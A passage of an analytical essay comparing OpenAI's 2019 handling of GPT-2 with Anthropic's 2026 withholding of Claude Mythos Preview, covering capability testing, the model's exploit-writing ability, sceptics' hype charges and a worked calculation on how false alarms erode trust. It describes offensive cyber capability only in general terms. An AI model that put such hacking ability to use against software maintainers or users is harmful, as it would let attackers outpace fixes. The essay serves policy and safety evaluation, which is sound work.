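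### Better tests or a stronger model?

| | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Passable prose, with a person picking the best samples | Working exploits, and flaws that experts had missed for decades |
| Threat model | Propagandists, spammers and trolls produce text in bulk | Attackers exploit flaws faster than maintainers can fix them |
| Threshold | None | Four, none of which covered cyberattacks |
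| Autonomy | Not assessed | Two of the four thresholds; a behaviour check before internal use |
| Who tested | OpenAI and four university groups | Anthropic, the British government's institute and private testers |
| Government interest | A hearing on deepfakes four months later | Talks with US officials by the time of the announcement; an order to suspend access to the successors |
| Time until public release | Almost nine months, for the same model | Nine weeks, for a safeguarded successor |

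The most important difference comes from the stronger model. Anthropic ran the same Firefox test on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and the British institute ran the same network simulation on both. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released to the public, did much worse. If OpenAI had had these tests in 2019, GPT-2 would have scored zero on all of them, and the results would have given no reason to withhold it.

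Brundage and colleagues had already imagined AI-written exploits in 2018, but no language model could write them then. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which is a good reason to test general models even when nobody has built them to be dangerous.

Better testing explains why Anthropic measured hacking ability first and withheld its model because of the results, whereas OpenAI withheld GPT-2 and then looked for evidence. OpenAI didn't need a stronger model to test first. It could have surveyed readers and compared GPT-2 with its predecessor before the announcement. Independent government testing is also an institutional gain, since the British institute had been tracking AI's hacking skills since 2023 and could compare the result with earlier ones.

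Some of the improvement in testing depended on the model's abilities, though. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges Anthropic ran from Cybench, a standard set of hacking puzzles, on every attempt, so such a test can no longer show how dangerous a model is. Carlini and colleagues turned to previously unknown flaws in real software, which a model can't find by remembering a published answer. This is a better test, but it is informative only once a model can find such flaws.

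### Publicity again?

Some people thought this was the same trick as in 2019. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of AI companies, summed up seven years of behaviour as "scare, hype, release". When Fable 5 came out, he pointed out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the world had not ended, that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after its warnings, and that Mythos was suddenly no longer too dangerous to release. He also noticed the shared names on the GPT-2 announcement.

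The later release supports the sceptics less than it seems to, because it fits what Anthropic had said in April. Anthropic said then that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview, but wanted to offer models of that class to everyone once it had better safeguards. It later released a successor with safeguards and kept the unrestricted version for vetted users. The sceptics have a stronger case about who decided. Anthropic had not said in April what test result the safeguards would have to reach, so the company that stood to profit from a release also judged when it was safe.

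Security experts were divided mainly over how much better the model was. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes the developer Simon Willison, who said that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz" but expected the caution to be warranted in this case. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, had independently noticed that AI-written reports of flaws had gone from laughable to serious within about a month. His observation supports the general worry, but not the claim that Mythos Preview was exceptional.

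Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, saw no evidence that Claude Mythos Preview found more flaws than earlier AI tools had. It found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. New flaws in curl are unusually hard to find because its maintainers had already used several such tools. But if those tools had found nearly all of curl's flaws, the ability to find flaws was not new.

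Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The researchers were less sure about its ability to find flaws. In May, reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations were 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic was also paying for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The researchers concluded that the abilities were more than hype but that the leap was clearer in writing exploits than in finding flaws, which seems about right.

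### The cost of warning early

Marcus used GPT-2 to discredit a warning about a very different model. Anyone arguing for testing in 2019 has to count this as a drawback. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how large the drawback could be.

Suppose a listener thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or to be seeking publicity. A careful developer's warnings come true 80% of the time and a publicity-seeker's 10%, so the listener gives the first warning a 45% chance of coming true. If the harm doesn't appear, the chance that the developer is careful falls to about 18%, or (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9). The listener then gives the next warning only a 23% chance, even if the danger is now real.

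The loss of trust depends on how confident the warning was. If the careful developer had given the harm only a 10% chance, the harm would have been equally likely not to appear whichever kind of developer gave the warning, and the listener would have had no reason to lose trust. OpenAI did hedge in 2019, but people forgot the hedges and remember its announcement as calling GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", which it never did.

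At OpenAI, the episode even became an argument against caution. In 2025 the company wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it had expected human-level AI to arrive in one sudden jump. Nolan reports that Miles Brundage, who had been closely involved in the 2019 decision and had since left OpenAI, said the decision had nothing to do with sudden jumps and that many security experts had thanked the company at the time. He feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which nobody could act without overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The blogger Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thought it would be disastrous to learn from GPT-2 only that OpenAI had looked silly, without understanding why the decision was a mistake.

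Jack Clark has been more self-critical. In *Import AI 375* (2024), he looked back on OpenAI's "very confident claims" of 2019. He thought well-informed forecasts of AI risks tend to come true eventually, but forecasters have a poor record of predicting their timing, scale and severity (quoted in Willison, *GPT-2 five years later*, 2024). That makes such forecasts a risky basis for policy, especially since governments rarely give up powers. Clark still stood by the 2019 announcement's other proposal, that governments should measure what AI systems can do.

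OpenAI could have tested GPT-2 for catastrophic capabilities without predicting a catastrophe, but in public it would have been hard to separate the test from a warning. Researchers who thought the fear of fake news was overblown would have found a test for weapons advice absurd, and the model's complete failure would have seemed to prove them right. OpenAI could have avoided most of this by keeping the test private, but then other developers would have learned nothing from it. A reasonable compromise might have been to report plainly that GPT-2 had failed and promise to repeat the test on its successors, though the press might not have reported it so plainly.

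The false alarm over GPT-2 did not stop people from acting in 2026. Around 50 organisations joined Anthropic's project at the start, and Engadget reported that the announcement appeared to make the Trump administration reconsider its stance on regulating AI. Anthropic's partners could also run the model on their own code and see what it found, so they didn't have to rely on the company's reputation. If OpenAI had warned people about weapons in 2019, they would have tried GPT-2, seen it fail, and had to take on trust the company's claim that a later model might succeed.
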